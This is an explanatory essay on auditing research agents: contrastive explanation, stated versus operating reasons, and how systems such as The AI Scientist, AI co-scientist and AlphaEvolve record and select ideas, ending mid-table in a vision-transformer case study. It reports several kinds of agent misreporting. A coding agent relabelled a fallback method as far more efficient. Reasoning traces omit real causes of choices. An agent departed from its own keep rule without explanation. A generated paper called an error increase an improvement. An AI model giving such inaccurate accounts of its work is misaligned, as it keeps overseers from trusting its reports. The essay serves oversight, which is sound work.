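# Reconstructing why a research agent pursued one direction over another

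## What it takes to explain why an agent chose one direction

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to do research. It proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, reads the results and picks what to try next. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. The scaffold is the software and instructions around the model that let it carry out a project: the prompts that set the task, the files that serve as memory, the tools, and the rules for keeping or dropping results.

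*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a fairly bare example. Six modules covered the stages from first idea to paper outline, each using the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a different prompt. Each prompt listed the files in a shared project folder, and the model could read, write and list files or send a search query to another model. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, built and ran the experiments and wrote a log at the end of each session. People still decided which four ideas went ahead, and they stopped most of the failing experiments themselves. Three of the four projects failed, and a conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted a paper from the fourth.

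Some agents work for hours with nobody watching. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed twelve researchers and research engineers whose runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours, and all twelve had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. The trouble is worst with directions. A direction is a line of work, such as a hypothesis or a method, that occupies several later steps, and the decision point is the step at which the agent chooses one direction over others. A bad command usually produces an error message, but a direction the agent never took produces no output and may not appear in the final write-up.

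### What a run leaves behind

An operator who comes back to a finished run normally finds four kinds of record.

The idea archive stores the ideas the system generated, with their descriptions. It can show that an option was written down before the decision point, but not whether the model passed over other options without recording them, or whether an old entry was still in the model's context when it chose.

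It helps to distinguish scores given to ideas from scores given to results. A rating of how promising an idea looks may predate the choice and may have influenced it. An error rate measured in an experiment that followed from the choice can make the choice look wise afterwards, but cannot have caused it.

The tool log, which lists the commands run, files changed and results returned, is the hardest of the four to dispute. It establishes what happened and in what order, but it doesn't contain the reasons for the agent's actions.

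To find the agent's reasons, the operator has to read its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Even a complete trace is not a full record of the decision. On long runs, many scaffolds use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary so that the model can continue. The operator may then have the full history on disk, while the model had only the summary when it chose. Ordinary logs also leave out the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes.

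### One choice, four questions

In a hypothetical case, an operator asks an agent to lower the error of a small language model over a weekend. By Saturday night the error has stopped falling, and the archive holds two untried ideas. Idea A is to change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training. Idea B is to change the data mix, the proportions of web pages, books and code in the training text. A is listed first, with a score of 7 out of 10 for promise, and B has a score of 6. The agent writes in the trace that the error jumps about from step to step, that this points to the optimiser, and that it will therefore try A. The tool log then shows an edit to the optimiser settings and a new training run, and B never comes up again.

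On Monday the operator asks why the agent took A, which could mean any of four things.

Explaining why an agent chose one direction requires answering four questions. The first is which options the agent considered. The archive lists A and B, and the trace might include a third that never reached the archive. The second is which rule selected among them. That rule is in the scaffold's code and prompts, which may have the software take the top score or may leave the choice to the model's judgement. The third is what reason the agent wrote down, which is in the trace in plain words. The fourth is what would have changed the outcome. For example, would the agent have taken B if the scores had been reversed, the error curve had been smooth, or B had been at the top of the list? Reading can't settle this last question directly, because all four records describe only the run that happened.

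### Rather than what?

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts: a topic (what happened), a contrast class (the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind) and a relevance relation (the sort of factor that counts as an answer). In his example, Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple. Her offer is not enough to explain why he ate the apple rather than refuse it, because that question asks for his motives.

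"Why A?" is ambiguous in the same way. The operator may want to know why the agent chose A rather than B, or why it chose A rather than stopping to write up the results, and a good answer to one question can be useless for the other. "The error had stopped falling" explains why the agent tried something new, but not how it chose between the optimiser and the data mix.

A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B" in a way that separates the two. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that it must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative. He starts from a weaker rule by David Lewis, who held in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Lewis's rule for contrasts asks for a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative occurred. By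 that rule, an invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went to Monash and not to Oxford. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford, even though it would no longer explain the choice.

Agent logs contain many answers that fail in this way. Suppose the scaffold runs only ideas that score at least 5, and A scores 7 while B scores 6. A passed because of its own score, which would not have been a cause of running B. But B passed too, so passing the threshold doesn't explain why the agent chose A over B. Written reasons such as "promising and cheap to test" fail in the same way when they fit both ideas.

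Van Fraassen also grades the remaining answers by how much they shift the odds towards what happened and away from its alternatives. An answer can do this even if it makes what happened less likely. In his schematic example, ten outcomes start at 9.9 per cent each, and a new fact lowers one of them to 9.0 per cent and the other nine to about 0.001 per cent. If the outcome at 9.0 per cent occurs, the fact explains why it occurred rather than any of the other nine. In the weekend run, news on Saturday that little computing time remained might have made stopping the most likely move and A less likely than before. The news could still explain why the agent chose A over B, if a new data mix needs a much longer run.

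This account leaves the choice of relevance relation to context, and Kitcher and a co-author objected that without further constraints it lets anything count as an explanation. For the operator's purposes, an easy constraint is to count only factors that made a difference to the choice.

### Stated reasons and operating causes

The stated reason is the one the agent wrote down for its choice, which here is the jumpy error curve. An operating cause is any factor that, if changed, would have changed the choice or its odds, and a choice may have several. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason matches the operating causes. To test it in the example, one would give the model the same text with a smooth curve in place of the jumpy one. If the agent then chooses A much less often, the jumpy curve helped cause the choice. If it chooses A just as often and still gives some reason for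 it, the stated reason was unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. A faithful reason can also be unsound, since a jumpy curve might have caused the choice and still be poor evidence of an optimiser problem.

In a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson points out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without having done it for that reason. He argues that a reason explains an action only if it was among the action's causes. People can be wrong about which of their reasons caused an action. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive was responsible. Davidson also remarks that what later emerges as *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time, so a sentence in a trace that gives a single reason for a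 choice may leave out others the agent considered.

His argument made the view that reasons are causes dominant again, though not everyone accepts it. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that philosophers who reject the causal view can also explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, by saying that some reasons are motivationally stronger. The operator doesn't have to settle that dispute, or decide whether a language model has beliefs or wants at all. A stated reason is a piece of text, and the operator can ask what difference the thing it describes made to the choice.

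Psychologists have asked the same about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked. In another experiment, subjects read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as her looks or whether she had spilt a cup of coffee, then judged her and reported how far each detail had swayed them. Their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how such details would influence people and gave nearly the same answers as the subjects, whether or not the subjects were right. Nisbett and Wilson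 concluded that people asked for their reasons mostly give a plausible theory of what would cause such a choice.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The two psychologists chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they grant that their studies do not show that people can never report accurately. Others later disputed the statistics behind the job-applicant result. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of the stockings study misidentifies what introspection is supposed to be about.

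For agents, the study is mainly useful as a source of a check on the stated reason. If a second model, shown only the descriptions of A and B, gives the same reason for preferring A, then the reason in the trace may be true but contains no inside information. The stocking experiment also suggests that the agent may have chosen A because it was listed first, a cause few operators would think of. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had responded, whereas an agent writes its trace before acting and then generates the action partly from that text. The written reason can therefore be one of the causes of the action. It need not be the whole cause, and researchers have found traces that omit a factor that demonstrably influenced the answer.

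### Rule, tendency or chance

The operating cause of A over B may lie in three places.

The reason for the choice may lie in the scaffold's rule. If the code picks the top-scoring idea, A won because its score of 7 was higher than the other idea's 6, and the remark about the error curve matters only if it helped produce the 7. Van Fraassen discusses the same pattern in university admissions, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Once you know the department, the applicant's sex doesn't change the odds of admission.

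The cause may be a tendency of the model. In this case, the model is given both ideas in the scaffold and prompted to choose, and it tends to favour optimisers. That preference may be a sensible response to jumpy curves, or it may appear whatever the curve looks like. Trehan and Chopra saw strong preferences of the latter kind. Their coding agent kept returning to familiar libraries and outdated commands despite explicit instructions. In one project, after a training run hit time limits with 1 per cent of its steps done, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one and described the replacement as far more efficient and in line with current research. Trehan and Chopra attribute such switches to a habit of retreating to simpler, familiar solutions when execution runs into trouble. Their explanation is convincing, but it is still an interpretation of a log.

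The choice may also have come down to chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same input can lead to different choices. If the odds were 55 to 45 in favor of A, and the draw produced A, there is little more to say about why the agent chose A rather than B. Van Fraassen would say that the question "why A rather than B?" presupposes some relevant factor, and that we should correct the question if there is none.

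The weekend log fits all three. They come apart only in what they predict for runs that did not take place:

| Change at the decision point | Scaffold takes the top score | Model leans towards A | Near-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated twenty times | A every time | A nearly every time | A and B both turn up often |
| Swap the two stored scores | B | Still A, unless the lean follows the scores | Little change |
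| Replace the jumpy curve with a smooth one | A | B if the lean depends on the curve, otherwise A | Little change |

A real case can fit more than one column. For example, a strict rule can act on a score that came from a lucky draw, and B might have had the 7 if the model had rated the ideas again. Reading the scaffold's code will often settle whether there was a strict rule. Telling a lean from a draw requires resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from the same saved point to see how often it chooses each option. Lipton wrote that ideally we would compare an instance with itself, but that with people we have to make do with someone similar. An operator with a saved run can come much closer to that ideal.

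### What the operator wants it for

Readers need to know why an agent chose a direction partly so that they can judge the result. Suppose the agent tries idea A before idea B, A lowers the error a little, and the agent reports that the optimiser was the bottleneck. That claim has some support beyond the final number if the agent chose A because of evidence in the error curve. But if A came first because of its place in a list, nobody has compared the two ideas, and B may be better. Suh and colleagues imagine an overnight run in which the agent narrows six model families to two. A reader who misses that step will think the findings are more general than they are.

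Correcting the agent's choice depends even more directly on knowing its cause. Lipton's example is a car that emits black smoke. A full list of the causes of the smoke would include many that also keep the engine running, and removing one of those would only stop the car. The owner needs to know why the car smokes rather than running normally. An operator who wants B to get a fair trial would rewrite a selection rule in the case described in the first column of the table, change the prompt or the model in the second case, and pay for both experiments in the third. If the error curve was never the cause, editing the prompt to discourage hasty talk about error curves would fix none of these cases.

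The operator may also be looking for an aim that nobody set. Suppose that at each of forty decision points the agent picks the direction that will improve its score soonest, and gives a different technical reason each time. Each reason could seem sound when checked on its own. The preference for quick gains would show only when someone compared the chosen directions with the rejected ones across all forty decisions, and even then it could come from the scaffold's scoring rule rather than the model.

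## Idea archives and scores in The AI Scientist and AI co-scientist

To compare the directions an agent took with the ones it passed over, an operator needs a record of both. Several research systems keep such a record and score the ideas in it. An idea's high score explains why the agent pursued it only if the system used the score to choose between ideas.

A selecting score is a number that the scaffold compares when it decides what to run next, while a recorded score is one it stores but never compares. The two can look identical in an archive. A recorded score can still have some influence if the scaffold pastes the archive into a later prompt, since the score is then part of the model's input.

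### How The AI Scientist fills its archive

The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and university partners, takes a topic in machine learning and produces finished papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. A run starts from a template, which is a small working experiment, and one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate. The system prompts a language model to propose an interesting new direction, given the ideas already in the archive. The model drafts an idea and revises it over several rounds, then the system adds it to the archive and repeats the process. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, giving the model every previous idea in full each time.

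In Lu and colleagues' runs, the model wrote 50 new ideas in addition to the seed ideas. A full run, including writing the papers, took about 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

Each entry has a short name, a title, a description of the experiment, and the model's numerical scores for its own idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty. After the ideas are complete, the model searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, and each entry gains a true-or-false field called "novel" with the model's verdict. This field is easy to confuse with the novelty score, which the model gave when it wrote the idea, before searching the literature.

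Lu and colleagues print one entry in full, from a run on diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. In the sixth round, the language model proposed splitting the denoising network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and having the network learn how much weight to give each. The model gave the idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, and the literature check marked it as novel. The entry has no field for what prompted the idea, what else the model considered in that round, or why it rated interestingness a 9.

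### Which fields decide what runs

Lu and colleagues describe only one filter on ideas, the literature check, which lets the system discard anything too close to published work. They describe no minimum for the three scores and no ranking by them. On their account, the two-branch idea's scores of 9, 8 and 8 did not affect whether it ran, and it would also have run with three 4s, provided it passed the check. An operator can test this for a particular release by searching its code for every line that reads a score field.

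The published counts for the diffusion template give a sense of how much the check decided. Each of four models, all from 2024 or earlier, worked through 51 ideas:

| Model | Ideas | Passed the literature check | Completed experiments | Finished papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 |

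Of the 204 ideas, 98 never became papers. The literature check removed 41, 55 failed during experiments, and 2 failed during the write-up. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the check removed two ideas and failed experiments removed eleven. So if an operator finds an idea in the archive with no paper attached, it is more likely that the experiments failed than that the system judged the idea and rejected it.

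Each model also searched for papers similar to its own ideas and judged the matches itself, so the novelty check isn't fully independent. Lu and colleagues warn that this makes the novelty counts hard to compare across models. A stored "true" would be easier to assess if the system saved the search queries and the papers they returned with it. The operator could then see whether the model had missed a close match or had found one and dismissed it.

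If ideas 6 and 7 both passed the check and both ran, the system never chose between them. The operator can instead ask why the archive contains one of these ideas and not some other one, and part of the answer is chance. *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, for example, ran the idea stage at a setting that leaves much randomness in the model's text. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) defines the probability that the idea stage, run again with the same prompt and context, would produce the same idea. To estimate it, one generates many candidates, has a language model group those that express the same idea, and divides the size of that idea's group by the total number of candidates. If three candidates in fifty proposed the two-branch network (an invented figure), its estimated probability would be 6 per cent. An operator who knew that would stop looking for a special reason why the system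 settled on two branches, though the estimate depends on how loosely the grouping model defines "the same idea".

### Scores that come back through the prompt

The three self-assigned scores may have had an indirect effect, because the model reads the archive containing them before each new proposal. The two-branch idea's 9 for interestingness, for example, might have led the model to propose similar ideas later. Testing this would require changing the score, leaving the rest of the archive unchanged, and generating the next idea many times. Later experiments take a similar approach by altering the options given to such systems.

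After each paper, an automated reviewer, a language model following a conference's guidelines, scores the result. In the formal design, these scores can go into the archive and inform later ideas. But Lu and colleagues say that in practice they generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so that more of the work could run in parallel, and that they saw no drop in average review scores as a result. The reviewer gave the two-branch paper an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection, but that score could not have influenced any later idea in these runs. Someone who had read only the description of the design could easily think the reviews did influence later ideas.

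There are no idea scores within a project. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, plans a list of experiments, runs the first, writes notes in the style of a lab journal and then plans the next based on the results, for up to five rounds. If an experiment crashes or runs out of time, Aider can try to repair it up to four times, so some experiments are abandoned simply because the retries ran out. For the others, the operator has the code changes, the results and the journal notes, which are ordinary stated reasons.

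The finished paper is a worse guide than the notes. The two-branch paper reported every experiment, which helps anyone tracing the project, and its main table matched the logs exactly. But it described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 per cent improvement, and it named the wrong graphics processor. Lu and colleagues also doubt its explanation of why the method worked. They suspect the network had become something like a mixture of experts, in which separate parts of a network specialise, and that the split between overall shape and local detail may have contributed little to the method's success.

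### Choosing the next node in version 2

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removes the templates and has the system write its experiment code from scratch. It also moves the literature search earlier, so the model can query Semantic Scholar while it is still forming an idea. This probably improves the ideas, but if the model changes an idea after a search, the archive may never include the earlier version.

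Idea selection also works differently. The launch code, quoted in the codepointer software blog's *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, takes one idea from the stored list by its position, which is set when the run starts. If someone picked the top-rated idea because of its score and typed its number, the command would show only the number. An operator who wants to know why idea 3 ran and idea 7 didn't should therefore start with the person or script that launched the job.

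To test an idea, version 2 of The AI Scientist searches a tree of experiments in which each node is one attempt. A language model writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code immediately. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it works, the system plots the results and passes the plots to a second model that can read images. If that model finds a problem, such as a missing legend, the system also marks the node as buggy.

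Yamada and colleagues list what each node stores:

- the experiment script and a written description of the plan
- any error message, the running time and the performance measurements
- a language model's comments on the run
- the plotting script, the locations of the figures and the image-reading model's comments on them
- the final status, buggy or not

At each step the system picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it uses best-first search, picking the working node that currently looks strongest and trying to improve it. A language model assesses strength from the measurements, the course of training and the quality of the plots.

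In a hypothetical tree with three nodes, C crashed, D reached 81 per cent accuracy, and E reached 79 per cent with smoother training curves. For simplicity, assume that the system extends one node at a time and that the preset probability of a repair is one half. Half the time, the system tries to repair C, whatever the other two scored. Otherwise the judge chooses between D and E, and it may well prefer E. If the next experiment descends from C, the system chose C by a random draw. If it descends from E, the stored accuracies would wrongly suggest D, so the operator needs to know how the judge assessed the curves. Yamada and colleagues don't include the judge's comparison or the result of the random draw in their list of what a node stores. Unless another log keeps them, the operator can see which node the system chose but has to guess how it chose it.

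The choices made by AIDE, an earlier system that inspired this search, are easier to reconstruct. Yamada and colleagues describe AIDE as giving each node a single number, such as accuracy on held-out data, and selecting nodes by those numbers. Anyone with the stored numbers and the selection rule can recompute the ranking. Version 2's judge assesses quality more broadly, but its rankings cannot be recomputed this way. To test the judge, an operator would have to rerun it several times on the same nodes.

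Some of version 2's rules can also produce behavior that looks like scientific reasoning. If a node has a good result but a plot with an unlabelled axis, the system leaves it out when choosing among working nodes until it has repaired the node, so a promising line of research can stall because of a plotting error. In the third of its four stages, which carries out the main research plan, the system suggests more complex experiments if the current ones finish far ahead of the time allowed. A reader of the log would see the agent turn to harder experiments and might assume that the easier ones had answered their question.

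At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next stage. This choice has the longest-lasting effect because all later work builds on it. The system then repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds to obtain averages and error ranges. The operator can use these repeats to check whether the selected node's result was due to luck, but they come too late to have affected the choice.

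### The people in the loop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) combines the two versions into one system that runs with or without a template. An archive entry now includes the model's reasoning about why the idea would be interesting to pursue, which gives reviewers at least a stated reason to examine. The filter the paper describes is still the literature check.

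Lu and colleagues also describe how people shaped the best-known result. The team submitted three papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. At each stage, the team selected the most promising outputs by hand, checking whether the idea suited the workshop's theme, whether the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whether the manuscript was properly formatted. Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost. That seems fair as a claim about the papers' contents, which nobody edited. But these three were submitted because people selected them, and even a perfect log of the software would not include the reasons for those selections.

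Sakana AI presents the *Nature* work as building on its earlier open-source releases. Researchers still compare newer methods with both versions, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* includes them among its baselines. This matters to operators because "The AI Scientist" in a 2026 paper may mean either version, and the step from archive to experiment differs between them.

### Debates and ratings in AI co-scientist

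Google's AI co-scientist, first described in 2025, proposes hypotheses for human scientists to test. It consists of several agents built on Gemini models. According to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, one agent reviews the ideas as a peer reviewer would, another runs a tournament among the vetted ideas, and others then refine and combine the best. A supervising agent divides up the research goal and allocates resources.

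The tournament runs on pairwise debates, each of which ends with a winner, and an Elo rating turns the results into a ranking. Elo ratings come from chess. Each competitor has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. If hypothesis a has rating Ra and hypothesis b has rating Rb, the expected score of a is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, E = 0.5. After the debate, the rating of a changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the update constant K sets how far a single result can move a rating. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises the rating more than beating a weak one.

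In an invented example, two hypotheses start at 1200 and K is 32. They debate once, and the first wins. Its expected score was 0.5, so it gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the other falls to 1184. A single judged debate may therefore set the order of two hypotheses, even though a gap of 32 points predicts that the leader would win only 54.6 per cent of further debates.

If the two meet again and the second hypothesis wins, it gains about 17.5 points, because the formula had given it a slightly lower chance of winning. The ratings become roughly 1201.5 for the second and 1198.5 for the first. Each has now won once, and the second leads only because its win came later. Under the same formula, the first hypothesis would need eight straight wins over the second to open a gap of about 190 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of three debates in four.

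AI co-scientist uses the ratings to select which hypotheses to refine and combine, so an early lead can bring an idea more development, which should make it easier to defend in its next debate. The winner may end up as the better hypothesis partly because of a debate that could have gone either way. A table of final ratings doesn't show whether this happened or the idea was stronger from the start. To find out, the operator needs the full list of debates in order, with the ratings before and after each and the version of the hypothesis that took part.

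It would also help to store how uncertain each rating is. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data to their causes, uses Glicko-2, a successor to Elo, because it stores a measure of uncertainty with every rating, which is useful when there have been few matches. *DataTrace* also treats ratings as directly comparable across models only when the tasks, tools, prompt, budget and starting values are the same. Similarly, a hypothesis rated 1300 in one tournament isn't directly comparable to one rated 1300 in another tournament with weaker entrants.

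Without knowing the exact update rule, an operator who sees a rating fall in a log can't tell whether the agent lost. *ART* (2025), a system that runs tournaments between language models to find the best response to a question, uses the same expected-score formula and a K of 32, but it scores a win by its margin. In its worked example, an agent rated 1600 beats one rated 1400 by 85 points to 70. That margin makes the win worth only 0.575, against an expected 0.76, so the winner's rating falls to 1594.1.

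None of this explains why the judging model chose one hypothesis over the other in a given debate. The debate transcript, if the system saves it, contains stated reasons, which may be good ones. But the choice might also have depended on the order in which the hypotheses appeared, much as position influenced the shoppers' choices in the stocking experiment. Rerunning the debate with the order reversed would be an easy way to test this.

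Google now offers Co-Scientist to researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. The system's developers published it in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that they intend it to work with a scientist always in the loop. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes an Elo-based tournament, now with new information added during the ranking. The system can search the web and use ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, and UniProt, a database of proteins. This probably improves the hypotheses, but two debates over the same pair may now rest on different evidence, so a log of results would have to include what the system had looked up by the time of each debate.

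Other groups have adapted the tournament as only one part of their selection process. Trehan and Chopra used a prompt modelled on it as one of four automated reviewers when they narrowed ideas drawn from more than 135 papers down to four ideas. They made the final choice after asking the original papers' authors about quality and feasibility. The tournament-style review may have put an idea on their shortlist, but it can't explain on its own why they pursued that idea.

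### When the rule includes a random draw

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, search for better computer programs by a process modelled on evolution. Each system stores programs with their scores. It picks some as parents, shows them to a language model, and asks for a new program that improves on them. It then scores the new program and can add it to the store.

The search draws parent programs at random, with stronger programs more likely to be chosen. The randomness is deliberate, because always extending the current best program could confine the search to small variations of one approach, when a weaker program might have led to better results.

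In an invented example, the store holds three programs with chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the system draws the third. The third program's score explains why its chance was 10 per cent, but only the random draw explains why the system picked it over the first, which was six times as likely. If the software saved its random seed, the number from which it generates its draws, the operator could replay the draw and get the same parent. This would confirm the log but would not reveal a reason for the choice.

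The chances also multiply along a line of descent. If the best program at the end of the run resulted from three such draws, with chances of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the chance of drawing that sequence of parents was 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.8 per cent. A second run would probably draw a different sequence, and might still reach an equally good program. Over a thousand draws, the weights explain very well why most of the effort went to high scorers, though they don't explain much about why any one parent was drawn.

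AlphaEvolve's scores are easier to check than those in The AI Scientist's archive. Trehan and Chopra note that AlphaEvolve needs a clear measure of success that a human expert has defined in advance. If someone asks why a program received its score, the operator can run the program through that measure again, whereas there is no comparable way to check a 9 in interestingness from The AI Scientist.

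### From the score to the judgement behind it

When a rule takes the higher of two scores, the difference between them explains the rule's choice. If the scores are a model's opinion, though, a full explanation also has to cover why the model gave them. In the weekend example, the rule chose A because A scored 7 and B scored 6, but the stored numbers don't show why the model gave those scores.

Part of a score may reflect the biases of the model that gave it. Lu and colleagues noticed that their models tended to overrate the interestingness, feasibility and novelty of ideas. They also compared their automated reviewer's decisions with the real outcomes of 500 papers submitted to a conference. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its own decisions, it accepted 95 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected. Setting the acceptance threshold at a score of 8 reduced that to 20 per cent, but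 the reviewer then rejected 61 per cent of the papers that the conference had accepted. For GPT-4o the team could set the threshold at 6, so a paper scoring 7 would have been accepted with GPT-4o as the reviewer but rejected with Sonnet 3.5.

Uniformly generous scoring needn't change which idea is chosen, because it raises the scores of both A and B. It matters when a rule uses a fixed threshold, or when two models have rated different ideas in the same archive. It also tends to compress scores near the top of the scale, so a one-point lead affects the choice more than it should.

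Resampling the ratings would show whether a one-point lead is stable. If both ideas' scores range from 6 to 8, the lead was partly luck, and any reason the model gave for the 7 would be an explanation of random variation.

Repeating the ratings requires the model's exact original input. Final archives often lack it, because entries change and later ratings overwrite earlier ones. Some newer controllers log each choice between rounds as it happens. For a scored archive, such a log would need the available candidates, their scores at the time, the selection rule, any random draw and the prompt used for each score.

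## A hundred logged experiments on a vision transformer

An operator can't tell from a stored score why an idea came up when it did. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to write down its motivation before every experiment. One general-purpose language model did all the research. Over about ten weeks, it tested roughly a hundred hypotheses, each a single design change, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

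The design was a vision transformer, a network that recognises images using attention. Attention is a calculation in which each part of the input, usually a patch of the image, draws on information from the other parts. In this project the agent could use attention only between channels, each of which maps where the network has detected a particular feature in the image. Most published recipes are designed for attention between patches, so the agent couldn't simply copy them.

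### The loop and its rule

At the start of each session, the agent read its research log, proposed a change, and wrote an entry giving its motivation, the exact edit, and the expected size and compute. From the second phase on, the agent also had to cite earlier work in the entry or state that the idea was its own extrapolation. It then submitted one training job and ended its turn. When the job finished, a script woke the agent, which added the accuracy and a short interpretation.

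This is a better record than most operators have. The agent wrote each motivation before it knew the result, so hindsight can't have shaped it. But the template has no field for the alternatives the agent considered.

The agent then applied a commit-or-discard rule. If the new accuracy beat that of the current best design, which Safdar and Saadeldin call the champion, the agent kept the change and the changed design became the new champion. Otherwise, it undid the change.

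A loop like this is a form of greedy hill-climbing, a search that tries one neighbouring option at a time and moves only if the score goes up. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by 0.1 points alone but raise it by 0.5 together. The agent tries each change separately, sees accuracy fall, and undoes it. Because each hypothesis changes only one thing, the agent never tests the pair. It also can't develop two rival designs side by side, or return to an older design that has since fallen behind.

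Other rules would sometimes keep a change that lowers the score. Simulated annealing, which *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) compares with the greedy rule, accepts a drop of d with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the search. With T at 0.2, the rule would accept a drop of 0.1 points about 61 per cent of the time, and the agent could then try the second change on top of the first.

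The agent did not follow its own rule strictly. It kept four changes that gained 0.01 points and discarded another, H55, that gained the same amount. P2-H2, which traded depth for width in the last stage of the network, is a stranger case. It scored 84.11 per cent, 2.77 points above the champion at the time and higher than the design that ended the phase, yet its status is "discarded". The published table of experiments doesn't include an explanation. One guess is that P2-H2 trained for longer, since some later entries specify 100 passes through the training data.

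Chance also affected the agent's route. Of the 35 changes the agent kept, nine gained 0.05 points or less, all of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. Each has 10,000 test images, so if the agent's scores came from those, a gain of 0.01 points means one more image classified correctly. Safdar and Saadeldin did not budget for repeating every kept experiment with different random seeds. Some of the designs the agent kept and built on may therefore have been no better than the ones they replaced.

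### What the agent took up and what it left

The run had four stretches, and the team decided when each one ended.

| Phase | Images | Experiments in the table | Kept | Accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 15 | 69.67% to 95.10% |
| 1b, with literature access | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 8 | 95.10% to 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | 17 | 2 | 77.65% to 77.91% |

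The first hypothesis, to add a standard processing layer after each attention step, gained 21.41 points, about four-fifths of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. In the last 29 experiments of Phase 1, the agent kept about one change in five, for an average gain of 0.17 points. It continued to propose plausible adjustments and did not conclude on its own that it needed a different kind of idea.

In Phases 2 and 3 the agent wrote every hypothesis as an extension of the current champion. It never went back to a discarded branch, even during long stretches without progress.

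The team's brief, which set out the research question and constraints, also named directions that the agent never pursued on its own initiative. These included training a small network to imitate a larger one, ordering the training from easy to hard, and using sparse attention, in which each channel draws on only a few others. Safdar and Saadeldin call this pattern success-chasing because the agent preferred ideas close to what had worked most recently.

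Sparse attention did appear later, as the first hypothesis of Phase 3. Just before that phase, the team had rewritten the brief, demanding bold structural ideas and listing five example directions. Sparse attention was one of them, and the agent went on to try versions of all five. The new brief is therefore the most likely reason the agent tried sparse attention in Phase 3 rather than in Phase 2, although the switch to ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs, came at the same time.

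The hypotheses are numbered up to 117, but the table, which has a row for each one submitted, has only 111 rows. The six missing numbers may be ideas that the agent wrote up but dropped before running them. If so, they are the closest thing in the record to a list of rejected options.

Safdar and Saadeldin also report that after a bold idea failed, the agent made only cautious proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Agents given the questions of two unpublished papers also dropped ambitious ideas early. It is harder to tell whether this is excessive caution, since a failure is also evidence, and trying something smaller may be the right response. The largest failure in the table, H3-8, lost almost 15 points, and the agent then settled on a single family of designs for most of the remaining run. But the first design in that family, H3-9, succeeded,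 so caution after failure and the pursuit of success explain this stretch equally well.

### The last ten hypotheses

The family used low-rank attention, in which each channel draws on a limited number of summaries instead of on every other channel. The rank is the number of summaries.

| Hypothesis | Change | Against the champion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3-9 | Low-rank attention in an added "funnel" block | +0.14 | Kept |
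| H3-10 | Stacked funnel blocks | −0.04 | Discarded |
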